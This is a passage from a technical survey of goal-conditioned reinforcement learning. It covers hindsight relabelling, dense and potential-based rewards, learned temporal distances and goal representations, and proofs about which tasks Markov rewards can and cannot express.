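Their remedy is to postpone that decision until after training, when a user can name the features that matter for a new request. During training, the software picks varying subsets of the features and signals to the agent which ones count. This raised average success to 55.0%, and a single trained agent could aim for the cube's position, its angle or the gripper's position. Matching the cube's position and angle together remained difficult. The user can choose only from features already defined, and Vélez García and colleagues acknowledge that images and real-world settings would need a different kind of query.

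A camera image doesn't come with a list of features. A photograph can serve as a goal, but it would almost never match the current view exactly, because a slight change of light alters thousands of pixels. The software needs either a learned measure of similarity or a program that finds the relevant objects. The physical robot of 2017 used a separately trained network to locate the box. But the robot only executed a finished policy, and all the relabelling had taken place in the simulator, so the experiment didn't show that the network's estimates could be good enough for learning outside the simulator. When Tangri and colleagues gave agents only camera images of simulated tasks, both contrastive methods beat relabelling.

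Learning on the physical robot would also have taken a long time. Plappert and colleagues trained the FetchPush arm for 4.75 million steps, which at 25 steps a second is about 53 hours of continuous movement. Somebody would have had to put the block back after each of the 95,000 episodes. Their harder hand tasks took 38 million steps, or more than 17 days. A simulator resets the scene instantly and reads the block's position from memory.

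Many different states can satisfy a household goal such as "wash up the dishes" or "fold the laundry", and one state can satisfy both. Matthews and colleagues, who mention these goals, argue that methods which assign each state a unique goal can't handle them directly. The original assumption is weaker, since φ only has to find *one* goal that the state satisfies, but even this can fail. If the goals are clean dishes and folded laundry, most of what an untrained robot does satisfies neither, so the software has no goal to relabel the episode with. An engineer could add intermediate goals such as "one plate is in the sink", but would then have to decide which intermediate results are worth learning and write a test for each.

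*VaDar* (2026) provides some evidence of this difficulty. It notes that researchers have mostly tested hindsight experience replay on reaching, pick-and-place and mazes, where "any state is a reasonable goal". It then applies the method to a simulated manipulation task from the LIBERO benchmark, in which the arm has to complete several stages in order. The agent first imitated demonstrations, and relabelling barely improved its performance after that. Supplying a suitable goal for each stage in turn didn't help either. This is a single task, and relabelling was a baseline in a paper about another method. But poor perception can't explain the failure, because the simulator provided exact object states.

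### The assumption as software

FetchPush stores an achieved goal and a desired goal, and lets researchers recompute the reward, because a shared software interface, GoalEnv, requires this of every environment. Plappert and colleagues released GoalEnv with the Fetch tasks in 2018, and the current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, still lists the same requirements. Plappert and colleagues call recomputable rewards a "necessary requirement" for algorithms like hindsight experience replay. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require them, because the agent receives rewards only for what it did.

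The interface lets researchers run any compatible algorithm on any compatible task, but whoever builds a task has to write φ and the reward function before any agent trains on it. A goal can take any format, such as a sentence or a picture, though every state still needs an achieved goal.

Other software then adopted the same requirements. Stable Baselines3's *HER*, a documentation page for a library of learning algorithms, states that relabelling works only with environments that follow the GoalEnv interface. By default the library uses the "future" strategy with four new goals per step, as in 2017, and it includes the bit-flipping puzzle as an example. *More Optimization Interfaces* shows that CERN, the particle physics laboratory, keeps a copy of GoalEnv in its own software for compatibility with older programs. Tasks that don't fit the interface need an adapter. Scilab-RL's *Add environment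 to MakeDictObs wrapper* explains that Meta-World's robot tasks can't recompute rewards afterwards, so the toolkit's developers add the missing parts in extra code.

### Goals without a task-specific definition

In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) wrote a more general adapter that turns an ordinary environment into a goal-conditioned one without a new definition for each task. Any observation can be a goal, and the agent reaches it when its current observation matches it exactly, or closely enough if observations are continuous. The agent picks its own goals during training and ignores the environment's reward. They compared three ways of picking goals: at random, favoring rarely visited places, and favoring goals that the agent reaches some of the time. All three used hindsight experience replay with DQN,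 and the baseline was DQN trained on the environment's reward.

The first environment, Cliff Walking, is a grid of 48 squares with a cliff along one edge. The self-directed agents found the best route slightly sooner than the baseline. They also learned to reach all 38 squares that can be destinations. The other ten are cliff squares, which send the agent back to the start. Early in training, the self-directed agents fell off the cliff more often than the baseline because they never received the 100-point penalty for falling.

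Frozen Lake is a slippery grid on which the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The self-directed agents took two to three times as long as the baseline to reach a similar level, and neither reached the best possible average reward of about 0.7. Preferring half-mastered goals worked worst. Some squares are so hard to reach that even a perfect agent often fails, and the software kept selecting them as if the agent still had something to learn.

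In the last environment, a car has to build up momentum to climb one of two hills, and the steeper hill earns the larger reward. The self-directed agents reached the top of the steeper hill sooner than the baseline but couldn't do so consistently. The baseline reached it in two of eight runs and learned to repeat it in one. Success on individual goals rose and fell sharply during training, although the average over many goals slowly improved.

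The method couldn't express the car's real objective, which was to get past a certain point at any speed. Each goal is a single observation, so it specifies both a position and a speed. Åström and colleagues are working on goals that cover ranges of values. Their method removes the need to write a goal mapping for each task, but the environment's designers still chose position and speed as the observations. If they had left out something important, the agent couldn't have made it a goal.

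### Evaluation without preset goals

An agent that sets its own goals is also harder to evaluate. With a preset goal space, researchers can train an agent on some goals and report its success rate on the rest. If agents invent their own goals, two of them may learn entirely different things, and researchers learn little by comparing their success rates. Colas and colleagues think that people should ultimately judge such agents by giving them goals and looking for what they are good at. Because science also needs more objective comparisons, they list five substitute measures, each of which still leaves something for the experimenter to decide.

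| What researchers measure | How | What the experimenter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Count how many different states or interesting interactions the agent has experienced | Which features of the state, or which interactions, to count |
| Generalisation | Test the agent on goals kept out of its training | Which goals are relevant |
| Transfer | Train the agent on a new task and see how fast and how well it learns | The new task and its reward |
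| Internal workings | Examine the goals the agent generates and the order in which it learns them | Which properties to look for |
| Robustness | Add impossible goals, distracting objects or changing conditions | The difficulties to add |

Åström and colleagues had to make such decisions too. The car has infinitely many possible goals, so they tested a spread-out sample of them. They also scored their agents by the external reward, which the agents had ignored in training.

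To compare methods, someone must therefore choose goals or criteria, but only for the test. The agent can train on other goals, including its own, as long as it can interpret the test goals afterwards. In practice, however, the test often influences the training. Vélez García and colleagues trained agents with the same algorithms and recordings, and those trained on only the features the test counts scored 36 percentage points higher than those trained on complete states. A researcher who sees only the two success rates could easily mistake a goal space fitted to the test for a better learning method.

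## Distance as the measure of success

Most of the rewards described so far depend on the straight-line distance between the coordinates of the achieved goal and the desired one. But the agent has to deal with the number of steps it still needs, called the *temporal distance*, and the designer cares about how close the situation is to what they want. These three measures often agree on an empty table but can differ widely in a maze.

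### A goal behind a wall

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the other side of a wall 1 metre thick. At point A, the robot is against the wall and 1 metre from the goal in a straight line, but it has to travel 9 metres to get there, 4 along the wall, 1 round the end and 4 back. Point C is on the last stretch of this route, with 3 metres of open floor between it and the goal.

A dense reward equal to the negative straight-line distance is −1 at A and −3 at C. A robot that goes from A to C therefore gets a lower reward, although it has covered two thirds of the route. If the robot moves 1 metre per step, the temporal distance is 9 steps from A and 3 steps from C, which correctly ranks C as closer to the goal.

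In a 20-step episode, the straight-line reward can make standing still the best policy. A robot that stays at A collects −20. A robot that walks to the goal passes through places more than 4 metres from the goal and collects about −20.9 on the way.

Now suppose that the last 3 metres of floor are covered in wet paint, and that a longer route avoids it. The designer would want the robot to take that route. But C is still 3 metres and 3 steps from the goal, because neither distance takes the paint into account.

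### Early experiments with dense rewards

In the first robot experiments the block lay on an open table, where a straight line is usually a good route for it. Dense rewards caused trouble even there. Andrychowicz and colleagues took the three tasks that their arm had learned with hindsight relabelling (pushing, sliding and lifting) and replaced the sparse reward with this one:

r = λ|g − x|ᵖ − |g − x′|ᵖ

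Here x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and λ and p are settings that the researchers varied. With λ = 0 and p = 1, the reward is the negative distance to the target. With λ = 1 and p = 1, it is how much closer the object moved to the target in that step. The learning algorithm, DDPG, failed on all three tasks with every version of the reward they tried, with or without relabelling. It also failed when they rescaled the rewards, capped large distances or added a term to draw the gripper towards the object.

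They suggest two reasons. One is that the reward and the test of success measure different things. An episode of pushing succeeds if the box ends up within 7 centimetres of the target, whereas the dense reward depends on the exact distance. The best of the dense rewards used the squared distance. An arm that always leaves the box 8 centimetres away never succeeds, and its squared error at the end of each episode is 64. An arm that puts the box exactly on the target half the time and otherwise misses by 12 centimetres succeeds in half its episodes, but it gets a lower reward because its average squared error is 72.

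The other reason is that dense rewards penalise clumsy attempts. If the box is 10 centimetres from the target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 centimetres in a random direction, the squared distance rises from 100 to 125 on average. A bad push usually leaves the sparse reward unchanged at −1, but under the dense reward an arm that can't yet aim does best to leave the box alone, and some of the agents learned not to touch it.

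Andrychowicz and colleagues had tried only simple formulas. They mention an earlier project in which a robot learned to stack one brick on another using a cost function whose five terms all needed careful weighting. They write that for any given task there is some reward that makes it easy, but finding that reward may take almost as much knowledge as programming the movements directly.

A year later, Plappert and colleagues got better results with dense rewards. They trained DDPG on the Fetch and hand tasks with sparse and dense rewards, each with and without relabelling, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Sparse rewards with relabelling worked best, but agents with relabelling could also learn from dense rewards. Without relabelling, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from, though DDPG often learned nothing on the hand tasks.

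Their first explanation is that with a sparse reward, the value function only has to tell successful states from failed ones, while with a dense reward the network has to approximate a complicated function of distances and rotations. They also point out that a dense reward favours the most direct strategy. A hand might do better to grip an object firmly before turning it, but only the turning brings the object closer to its target rotation.

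Both the tasks and the training set-up had changed since 2017, so the two papers don't show why dense rewards worked in one and failed in the other. The results without relabelling suggest that dense rewards help by giving the agent information before its first success. Relabelling also does this, but without penalising failed attempts.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 how to add guidance to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. The agent then receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for each step from s to s′:

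F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

Σₜ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. In an episode that never ends, discounting makes the final term vanish.

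In the maze, a designer could keep the sparse reward and use the negative straight-line distance as the potential. Without discounting, the first metre along the wall from A then has a bonus of −0.41, but later bonuses on the route offset this loss. Standing still gives no bonus and a reward of −1 per step, so it is no longer the best policy.

The proof does not cover how fast the agent learns. The first few steps away from A still bring a penalty, which could discourage an untrained robot. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, which without discounting is the negative temporal distance. A step along the shortest route would then earn −1 + 1 = 0, standing still would earn −1, and a step in the wrong direction would earn −2. The robot could find its way by looking one step ahead, but the designer would need to know the temporal distance from every point, which amounts to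 having already solved the maze.

With λ = 1, Andrychowicz and colleagues' dense reward resembles a potential-based bonus, but it lacks the discount factor γ and replaced the sparse reward instead of being added to it. Its failure is therefore not evidence against potential-based shaping.

### Learning distances from experience

If the designer doesn't know the temporal distance, the agent can try to learn it. Kaelbling (1993) did this with a table for small worlds, and Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) did it for camera images in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Their method trains a network to predict the number of steps, j − i, between two moments i and j from the same episode. The agent then uses the negative of the predicted distance to the goal as a dense reward, improves its policy, collects new episodes and updates the network.

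The predictions are flawed because they only cover cases in which the agent got from one state to the other. Suppose a risky route takes two steps but usually ends in a trap, while a safe route takes three. Every recorded arrival by the risky route took two steps, so its distance is 2 even if it works only one time in a hundred. An agent that minimised the predicted distance would always take the risky route. Hartikainen and colleagues instead have the agent minimise the sum of the distances over the whole episode. A trapped agent stays far from the goal, so its total is large. This method also worked better in their simulations, where nothing was random, and they say they don't fully understand why.

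A physical robotic hand with nine joints used the method to learn to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ten times during the first four hours, a person compared the outcomes of several recent episodes and picked the one closest to the desired result. Nobody wrote a reward function. The hand did about as well as one trained with a hand-designed dense reward. In a simulated version of the task, an agent with a sparse reward and hindsight relabelling learned from exact positions but not from images.

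A distance learned this way depends on the current policy. If the agent takes a detour between two places, the network learns the length of the detour. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, aim for the shortest possible distance instead, and use the fact that it must obey the *triangle inequality*:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

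The temporal distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z, because going through y is one possible plan. The distance from a state to itself is zero. Straight-line distances follow both rules too, but they are symmetric, and temporal distances often aren't. A robot arm can quickly push a block off a table but may never be able to get it back. A symmetric distance would give both directions the same length, so it would be wrong about at least one. A function that follows the two rules but may be asymmetric is called a *quasimetric*. Wang and colleagues proved that the optimal value functions for reaching goals are exactly the negatives of quasimetrics.

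They explain their training method with chains. If several chains connect two objects and someone pulls the objects apart, the objects stop when the shortest chain is taut. The method likewise makes the predicted distance between random pairs of states as large as possible, but doesn't let the distance across any recorded step exceed that step's cost. In the maze, the route from A to the goal has nine steps, each with a cost of 1. By the triangle inequality, the predicted distance can't exceed 9, and training pushes it up to that limit.

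Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. On a scale where an agent with full knowledge of the physics scores 100, the method averaged 86 over nine goals, and a version with a symmetric distance averaged 73. Both scored about 96 when the only goal was the top of the hill. Ordinary Q-learning with relabelling averaged 22 over the nine goals, but 86 with a network that could represent only quasimetrics, so the quasimetric structure accounted for most of the improvement on this task. On FetchPush, a harder task, Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric network did poorly, while the full method needed about a fifth as much experience as contrastive reinforcement learning.

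The derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a jump took the agent to the goal only once in a hundred attempts, the rule for recorded steps would still treat the goal as one step away. Hindsight relabelling similarly overvalues actions that succeed by luck.

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which compares the later states of an episode with states from other episodes, estimates a probability instead of a number of steps. According to *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the ideal score for taking action a in state s with goal g is:

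f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g later | s, a) / p(g) ]

Suppose the goal makes up 2% of all later states in the recordings, but 8% of those that follow one action and 4% of those that follow another. Dividing by 2% gives scores of 4 and 2, so the agent chooses the first action. A later state is one reached after a random delay, which averages 100 steps if γ is 0.99. Reaching the goal sooner counts for more, so the score falls as the temporal distance grows.

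These probabilities describe the behaviour in the recordings, which may be far from optimal. On the hill-climbing task, where the recorded car had driven at random, the contrastive agent averaged 54 over the nine goals, and its results varied greatly from run to run.

Each of these methods takes some decisions away from the designer and leaves others:

| Method | What the agent learns | What the designer no longer provides | What people still decide |
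|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamical distance learning | Average number of steps between two states under the current policy | A dense reward | Which outcome is the goal, by picking examples |
| Quasimetric learning | Lowest total cost of getting from one state to another | A distance between states | The cost of a step, the goals, and how to collect varied experience |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | How likely a goal is to come up later | A distance, a tolerance and a reward | Which features a goal contains, and how much a delay matters |

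The contrastive experiments include such a choice. In most tasks the goal was a complete state or image, but for a four-legged robot in a maze the researchers used only its horizontal position. With a complete state as the goal, the learned temporal distance would have included the steps needed to get every leg into the right posture. None of the three methods would account for the wet paint in the maze, either, unless it slowed the robot down.

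### Do better goal representations help?

A temporal distance can also serve as a description of the goal. The policy normally receives the goal's raw coordinates or an image of it. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose describing a goal by its temporal distances from all other states:

z(g) = the function that assigns to each state s the distance d*(s, g)

Here d* is the smallest possible temporal distance. If A and C were the only two states on the list, the goal behind the wall would have the representation (9, 3), and point A would have (0, 6). The two points have similar coordinates, but their representations differ widely because the robot takes a long time to get from one to the other.

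Park and colleagues proved that this representation contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also proved that irrelevant noise does not affect it if each observation can come from only one underlying situation. Two photographs of the same scene in different light then have the same representation, because the agent needs the same number of steps to reach either.

A complete list of distances is impractical for a robot, so their method learns a shorter one. It trains a value function that combines a vector for the state with a vector for the goal, then gives the goal vector to a separate policy. They tested this on 13 OGBench tasks with GCIVL, an algorithm that estimates values from recordings and imitates the recorded actions that turned out better than expected. Average success rose from 34% with raw goals to 41% with the learned vectors. The largest gains were in manipulation,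 for example from 35% to 60% on a task with two cubes. Success did not improve in the two simplest mazes, and it fell from 47% to 31% in a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball.

An accurate value function doesn't guarantee a good goal representation. Hyeon, Park and colleagues prove this in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) with the example of an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. If the agent is at 5, the goals 4 and 6 are both one step away and have the same value, but they require opposite actions. A representation that contains only the distance |s − g| is therefore enough to compute the value exactly, but not to choose a direction.

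They call a representation z *action-sufficient* if it meets this condition:

I(A; G | S, z) = 0

I is the conditional mutual information. The condition means that, given the state S and the representation z, the goal G provides no further information about the optimal action A. On the number line, a representation that contains only the direction of the goal satisfies this condition, although it isn't enough to compute the value.

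This doesn't contradict the proof by Park and colleagues, whose representation contains the distances from *all* states. The distance from state 6 is 0 if the goal is 6 and 2 if the goal is 4, so the agent can tell the two goals apart. But a learned representation compresses these distances and may lose information the policy needs.

Hyeon and colleagues checked this in a grid world of 16 squares with two movable cubes, where they could compute the optimal actions and values exactly. They compared many representations and found that success depended much more on action sufficiency than on how well a representation preserved the values. On OGBench, they then tested a hierarchical agent, in which one policy proposes intermediate goals and another carries them out. Such an agent usually gets its goal representation from training the value function, but they trained the representation together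 with the policy that chooses the actions. Success rose from 16% to 41% on a task with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. With raw goals, the same kind of agent scored 23% on the three-cube task. However, on a task with two cubes, an algorithm with neither a hierarchy nor a learned representation scored 69%, against 42% for the improved hierarchical agent.

### A test with exact distances

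A learned representation can help for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its distances. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (September 2026) tested the effect of accuracy separately by giving agents exact temporal distances. They used five OGBench mazes, in which the agent controls a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid. A search algorithm computed the length of the shortest route from each of up to 256 landmarks to every cell of the maze. The researchers replaced the learned representation with these distances and kept the rest of the training the same.

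There were nine comparisons between exact and learned distances, five with GCIVL and four with a contrastive algorithm. In six of them, the difference in results was too small to distinguish from chance. Exact distances did better in two of the others and worse in one. With GCIVL, agents succeeded in 48% of episodes on average with exact distances and 51% with learned ones.

The researchers then corrupted the exact distances. At its most extreme, the noise partly reversed the order of distant goals, so that farther ones tended to look closer. This lowered the four-legged robot's success in a large maze by only 5 to 6 percentage points, again within the range of chance. Finally, they gave each cell a list of random numbers that identified it but contained no information about distance. GCIVL succeeded in 32% of episodes with these random numbers, 30% with exact distances and 32% with learned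 distances.

Success was about 40 points higher when the same kind of random numbers described the robot's current position instead of its goal. Sakib and colleagues then developed a version that needs no map. It adds 256 sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates to the state, which makes different positions easier for the network to tell apart. With these *position features* and the learned goal representation, success in the large maze rose from 32% to 84%. The robot's coordinates are only 2 of the 29 numbers in its state, so the network may have made too little use of them before. But only rescaling the coordinates made the results much worse, and the exact mechanism is unknown.

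Sakib and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in these mazes is how the state is represented, not the goal. This also casts doubt on an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, in which exact distances helped an agent solve a puzzle with coloured buttons. That experiment used distances to represent both the goal and the current state, so the benefit may have come from the state representation.

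One of the study's results narrows the conclusion. The network normally receives the state and the goal representation as a single list of numbers. In an additional test, the researchers used *cross-attention*, which weights the landmark distances according to the robot's current state. Success then rose from 30% to 63% with exact distances, but only from 32% to 36% with learned ones. Accurate distances therefore helped a network that could use them. Part of the gain probably came from the extra use of the robot's state, because cross-attention added little when the state already had its own position code.

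The goal representation still mattered with position features. These features alone raised success with raw goals from 16% to 71%, and the learned goal representation added another 13 points. The results also don't rule out moderate effects in either direction. In the large maze, for example, the data are compatible with exact distances being 11 points worse than learned ones or 7 points better.

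The distances are also exact only in a limited sense. The search counted steps between maze cells, which leaves out the time a four-legged robot needs to turn round or position its legs. By using cells, the researchers had already assumed that only location matters. Even the random numbers did not include the joint angles found in a complete goal state, which may be why they did so much better than raw goals.

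It is harder to know what to leave out in manipulation, where a task may depend on the positions of several objects. Park et al. and Hyeon et al. found their largest gains there, and a study of mazes can't show that those gains weren't real. Cross-attention didn't help in the two manipulation tasks that Sakib et al. tried. They didn't test position features on images, so the advantage of ignoring changes in lighting is also untested.

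The mazes also contain nothing that a designer would want the robot to avoid. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal, so even if there were wet paint on the way, a robot that walked through it would score as well as one that went around it.

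## What goals in a fixed space can and cannot express

The reward doesn't depend on the wet paint in the maze or on a glass of water on the FetchPush table. The glass isn't part of the achieved goal, which contains only the block's coordinates. The robot's coordinates can describe the painted area, but the goal is a single target location, so the robot isn't penalized for crossing the paint to reach it.

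### Trajectories with the same achieved goals

A short proof covers the glass. Suppose that the reward depends only on the achieved goal and the desired goal:

r = R(φ(s′), g)

R can be any function, sparse or dense. Take two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) of T steps each. The first passes through the states s₁, …, s_T and the second through u₁, …, u_T. At every step the achieved goals are the same, so φ(sₜ) = φ(uₜ). Then for every goal g:

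Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(φ(sₜ), g) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(φ(uₜ), g)

The sums are equal because their corresponding terms are equal. Both trajectories therefore earn the same return under every goal, so no goal can express a preference for one over the other. The same is true of two policies that produce each sequence of achieved goals with the same probability, since their expected returns are equal.

The rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for hindsight experience replay have this form. In one of their examples, the state is a point (x, y) and a goal specifies only x. Two walks with the same x at every step earn the same return, however far apart they are in y. Two FetchPush episodes in which the block moves identically also earn the same return, even if the arm's elbow sweeps a glass off the table in one of them. Changing the target, the tolerance or the distance would not make the reward distinguish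 these episodes. That requires a finer goal mapping, and XLand's long list of predicates is one way to get it.

The proof assumes that the reward includes no penalty for actions. If the designer subtracts a penalty c(a) for violent movements, a gentle push can earn more reward than a rough one that moves the block in the same way. But this penalty is the same for every goal, so a user who chooses only g can't remove it or ask for a rough push when one would be useful.

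The proof also assumes that both trajectories last equally long. A designer might add a rule that ends the episode when the glass breaks, but the rule's effect depends on the reward values. With a reward of −1 per step, an arm that can't reach the target in time receives −50 over a full episode of 50 steps, but only −10 if it breaks the glass at step 10. The rule meant to protect the glass therefore gives the arm a higher return for breaking it. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, ending the episode early can never increase the return.

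### Five difficult requests

Even if φ returns everything relevant, a sparse reward depends only on when the agent is within tolerance of a single target, and many ordinary requests don't have this form.

A target alone cannot express the task of reaching a target without crossing a certain region. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1 if it ends away from the target and 0 if it ends on it. A robot can reach the target in 5 steps through wet paint or in 8 steps around it, and stays there once it arrives. Without discounting, the short path has a return of −4 and the long path −7, so the robot gets a higher return by walking through the paint. Discounting doesn't change this. Moving the target onto the long path would only make the robot stop there. A user could give the robot a series of targets, but this amounts to planning the route by hand, and the robot would still take the shortest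 path between targets.

Another request is to jump twice. Colas and colleagues call this a time-extended goal because judging whether the agent has completed it requires observing a sequence of states. The robot stands in the same posture after one jump as after two, so a target posture can't distinguish one jump from two.

A user who asks a robot to "keep the vase as it was" while moving a block probably wants the robot to leave the vase alone. If φ includes the vase's position, the user can copy its current coordinates into the goal, along with a target for the block, but this only requires the vase to be in a certain position. Until the block reaches its target, the reward is −1 wherever the vase is, so the robot loses no reward by pushing the vase aside and putting it back, provided this takes no extra time. And if the user moves the vase halfway through the episode, the robot has to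 return it to its old place to earn any reward of 0.

Colas and colleagues also discuss goals that combine optimisation with a constraint, such as walking as fast as possible while keeping power consumption below a limit. Reaching a particular speed does not complete this goal. If the target is 2 metres per second, the robot earns no extra reward for going faster. If the target is an impossible 100 metres per second, the sparse reward is always −1, although a dense reward would favour the highest speed the robot can manage. Neither target limits power consumption. In an earlier study that Colas and colleagues describe, an agent set its own constraints while trying to limit the health and economic costs of simulated epidemics. It could constrain only the values of those costs, and each constraint required training an additional Q-function.

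Their last example is the goal of getting the red ball that was on the left of the sofa yesterday. Today there may be two red balls in the room, and nothing in the current state shows which one was beside the sofa. A user who remembers could enter that ball's coordinates, but then the user has already worked out which ball the request refers to.

A goal-reaching reward favors the short path through the paint, but adding a penalty can correct this. Suppose the short path spends three steps in the paint and the designer adds a penalty c for each. Its return becomes −4 − 3c, which is worse than the long path's −7 if c is greater than 1. The new reward is still a *Markov reward*, meaning one computed from the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). However, no Markov reward can specify jumping exactly twice if the state describes only the robot's body. The state is then identical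 after the first and second landings, so the reward cannot favor jumping again after the first and stopping after the second.

### Tasks beyond any Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this more general limit. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to an agent, Bob, only through rewards. Her task can take three forms:

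1. **A set of acceptable policies.** All other policies are unacceptable.
2. **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might consider some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
3. **A partial ordering of trajectories.** An example is to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or failing that, a subgoal in under 20.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. It proves that for each form there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. In one example, an agent with two states and two actions must take a different action in each state. A household version would be a robot that cleans the kitchen and the bathroom in turn and should use the red cloth in one and the blue cloth in the other. It doesn't matter which cloth goes with which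 room, and the state records only which room the robot is in.

Let k(red) be the total reward for always using the red cloth in the kitchen, let b(red) be the same for the bathroom, and define k(blue) and b(blue) in the same way. Then:

[k(red) + b(blue)] + [k(blue) + b(red)] = [k(red) + b(red)] + [k(blue) + b(blue)]

The left side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. But both sides add the same four numbers, so they are equal, and no Markov reward can express the rule.

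Alice could avoid the problem by insisting on red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can always express one deterministic policy, by giving +1 for the action that policy takes and −1 for any other. But Alice would have to know the right action in every state, which leaves Bob little to work out.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. For a known, finite environment, their algorithms efficiently determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. But for some tasks, no single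 reward works in every environment, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a stricter test, in which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks *all* policies correctly. They argue that agents seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones. They examine three classes of tasks and find that Markov rewards can't express most of the tasks in each class.

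A reward that is a weighted sum of several objectives may not single out the behaviour a designer wants. Suppose that at each moment a robot can either walk at 1 metre per second, using 10 watts, or run at 3 metres per second, using 40 watts, and that its average power must not exceed 20 watts. It goes fastest within that limit by running a third of the time and walking the rest, which averages about 1.67 metres per second. If the reward is speed − w × power, the robot does best to run all the time when w is less than 1/15 and to walk all the time when w is more than 1/15. At exactly 1/15 every mixture earns the same, so no weight makes running a third of the time better than everything else.

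Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking of a task with several objectives, then some weighted sum of the objectives does too. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward can express limits like the one on power, strict priorities, or rankings by the worst result on any objective. This also means that when goals consist of weights, as in Agent57, changing the weights can make an objective more important but can't turn it into a limit.

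Suppose one route takes 4 steps half of the time and 14 steps the other half, while another always takes 10. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent prefers the first route because its average is 9 steps. A user with an appointment in 12 steps would prefer the second. Economists usually model this kind of risk aversion by applying a curved function to the original payoffs, so that very bad outcomes count for more. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't do this if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. In that case, if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so one can't be a curved function of the other. Exceptions can exist in particular environments, where only some trajectories are possible, but a designer would need to know the environment in detail to use them.

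**Possibility.** "You should always be *able* to return to the start" is a requirement about what the robot could do, whether or not it ever returns. Skalse and Abate call this a *modal* property. If the designer knows the building, an ordinary reward can penalise every place the robot can't return from. In a building with different doors, those places change. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They mention avoiding side effects as a use for modal tasks. For example, an owner might not mind the robot moving a vase as long as somebody can put it back.

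Agents can still learn some of these tasks. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for particular tasks in all three classes, but those algorithms maximise something other than the expected sum of one Markov reward.

### When a reward is enough

The *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

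- **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
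- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. With those alone a reward already exists, but it may depend on the entire history. The fifth makes it Markov. The value u of a history h that follows a step t is then:

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

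The discount factor can vary from step to step, but it is constant in the usual definition of return. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The rule about the cloths breaks the fifth condition. Using the red cloth in the kitchen makes blue better for the bathroom, and using blue in the kitchen makes red better. The choice in the kitchen therefore reverses the preference in the bathroom, whereas multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 can only shrink a difference or remove it.

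The power limit violates independence. Always walking is better than always running, because running exceeds the limit of 20 watts on average power. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot moves or rests, and resting uses no power, then running half the time averages 20 watts and 1.5 metres per second, while walking half the time averages 5 watts and 0.5 metres per second. Both are within the limit, so running is better in this case. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained tasks don't always count as goals in their sense.

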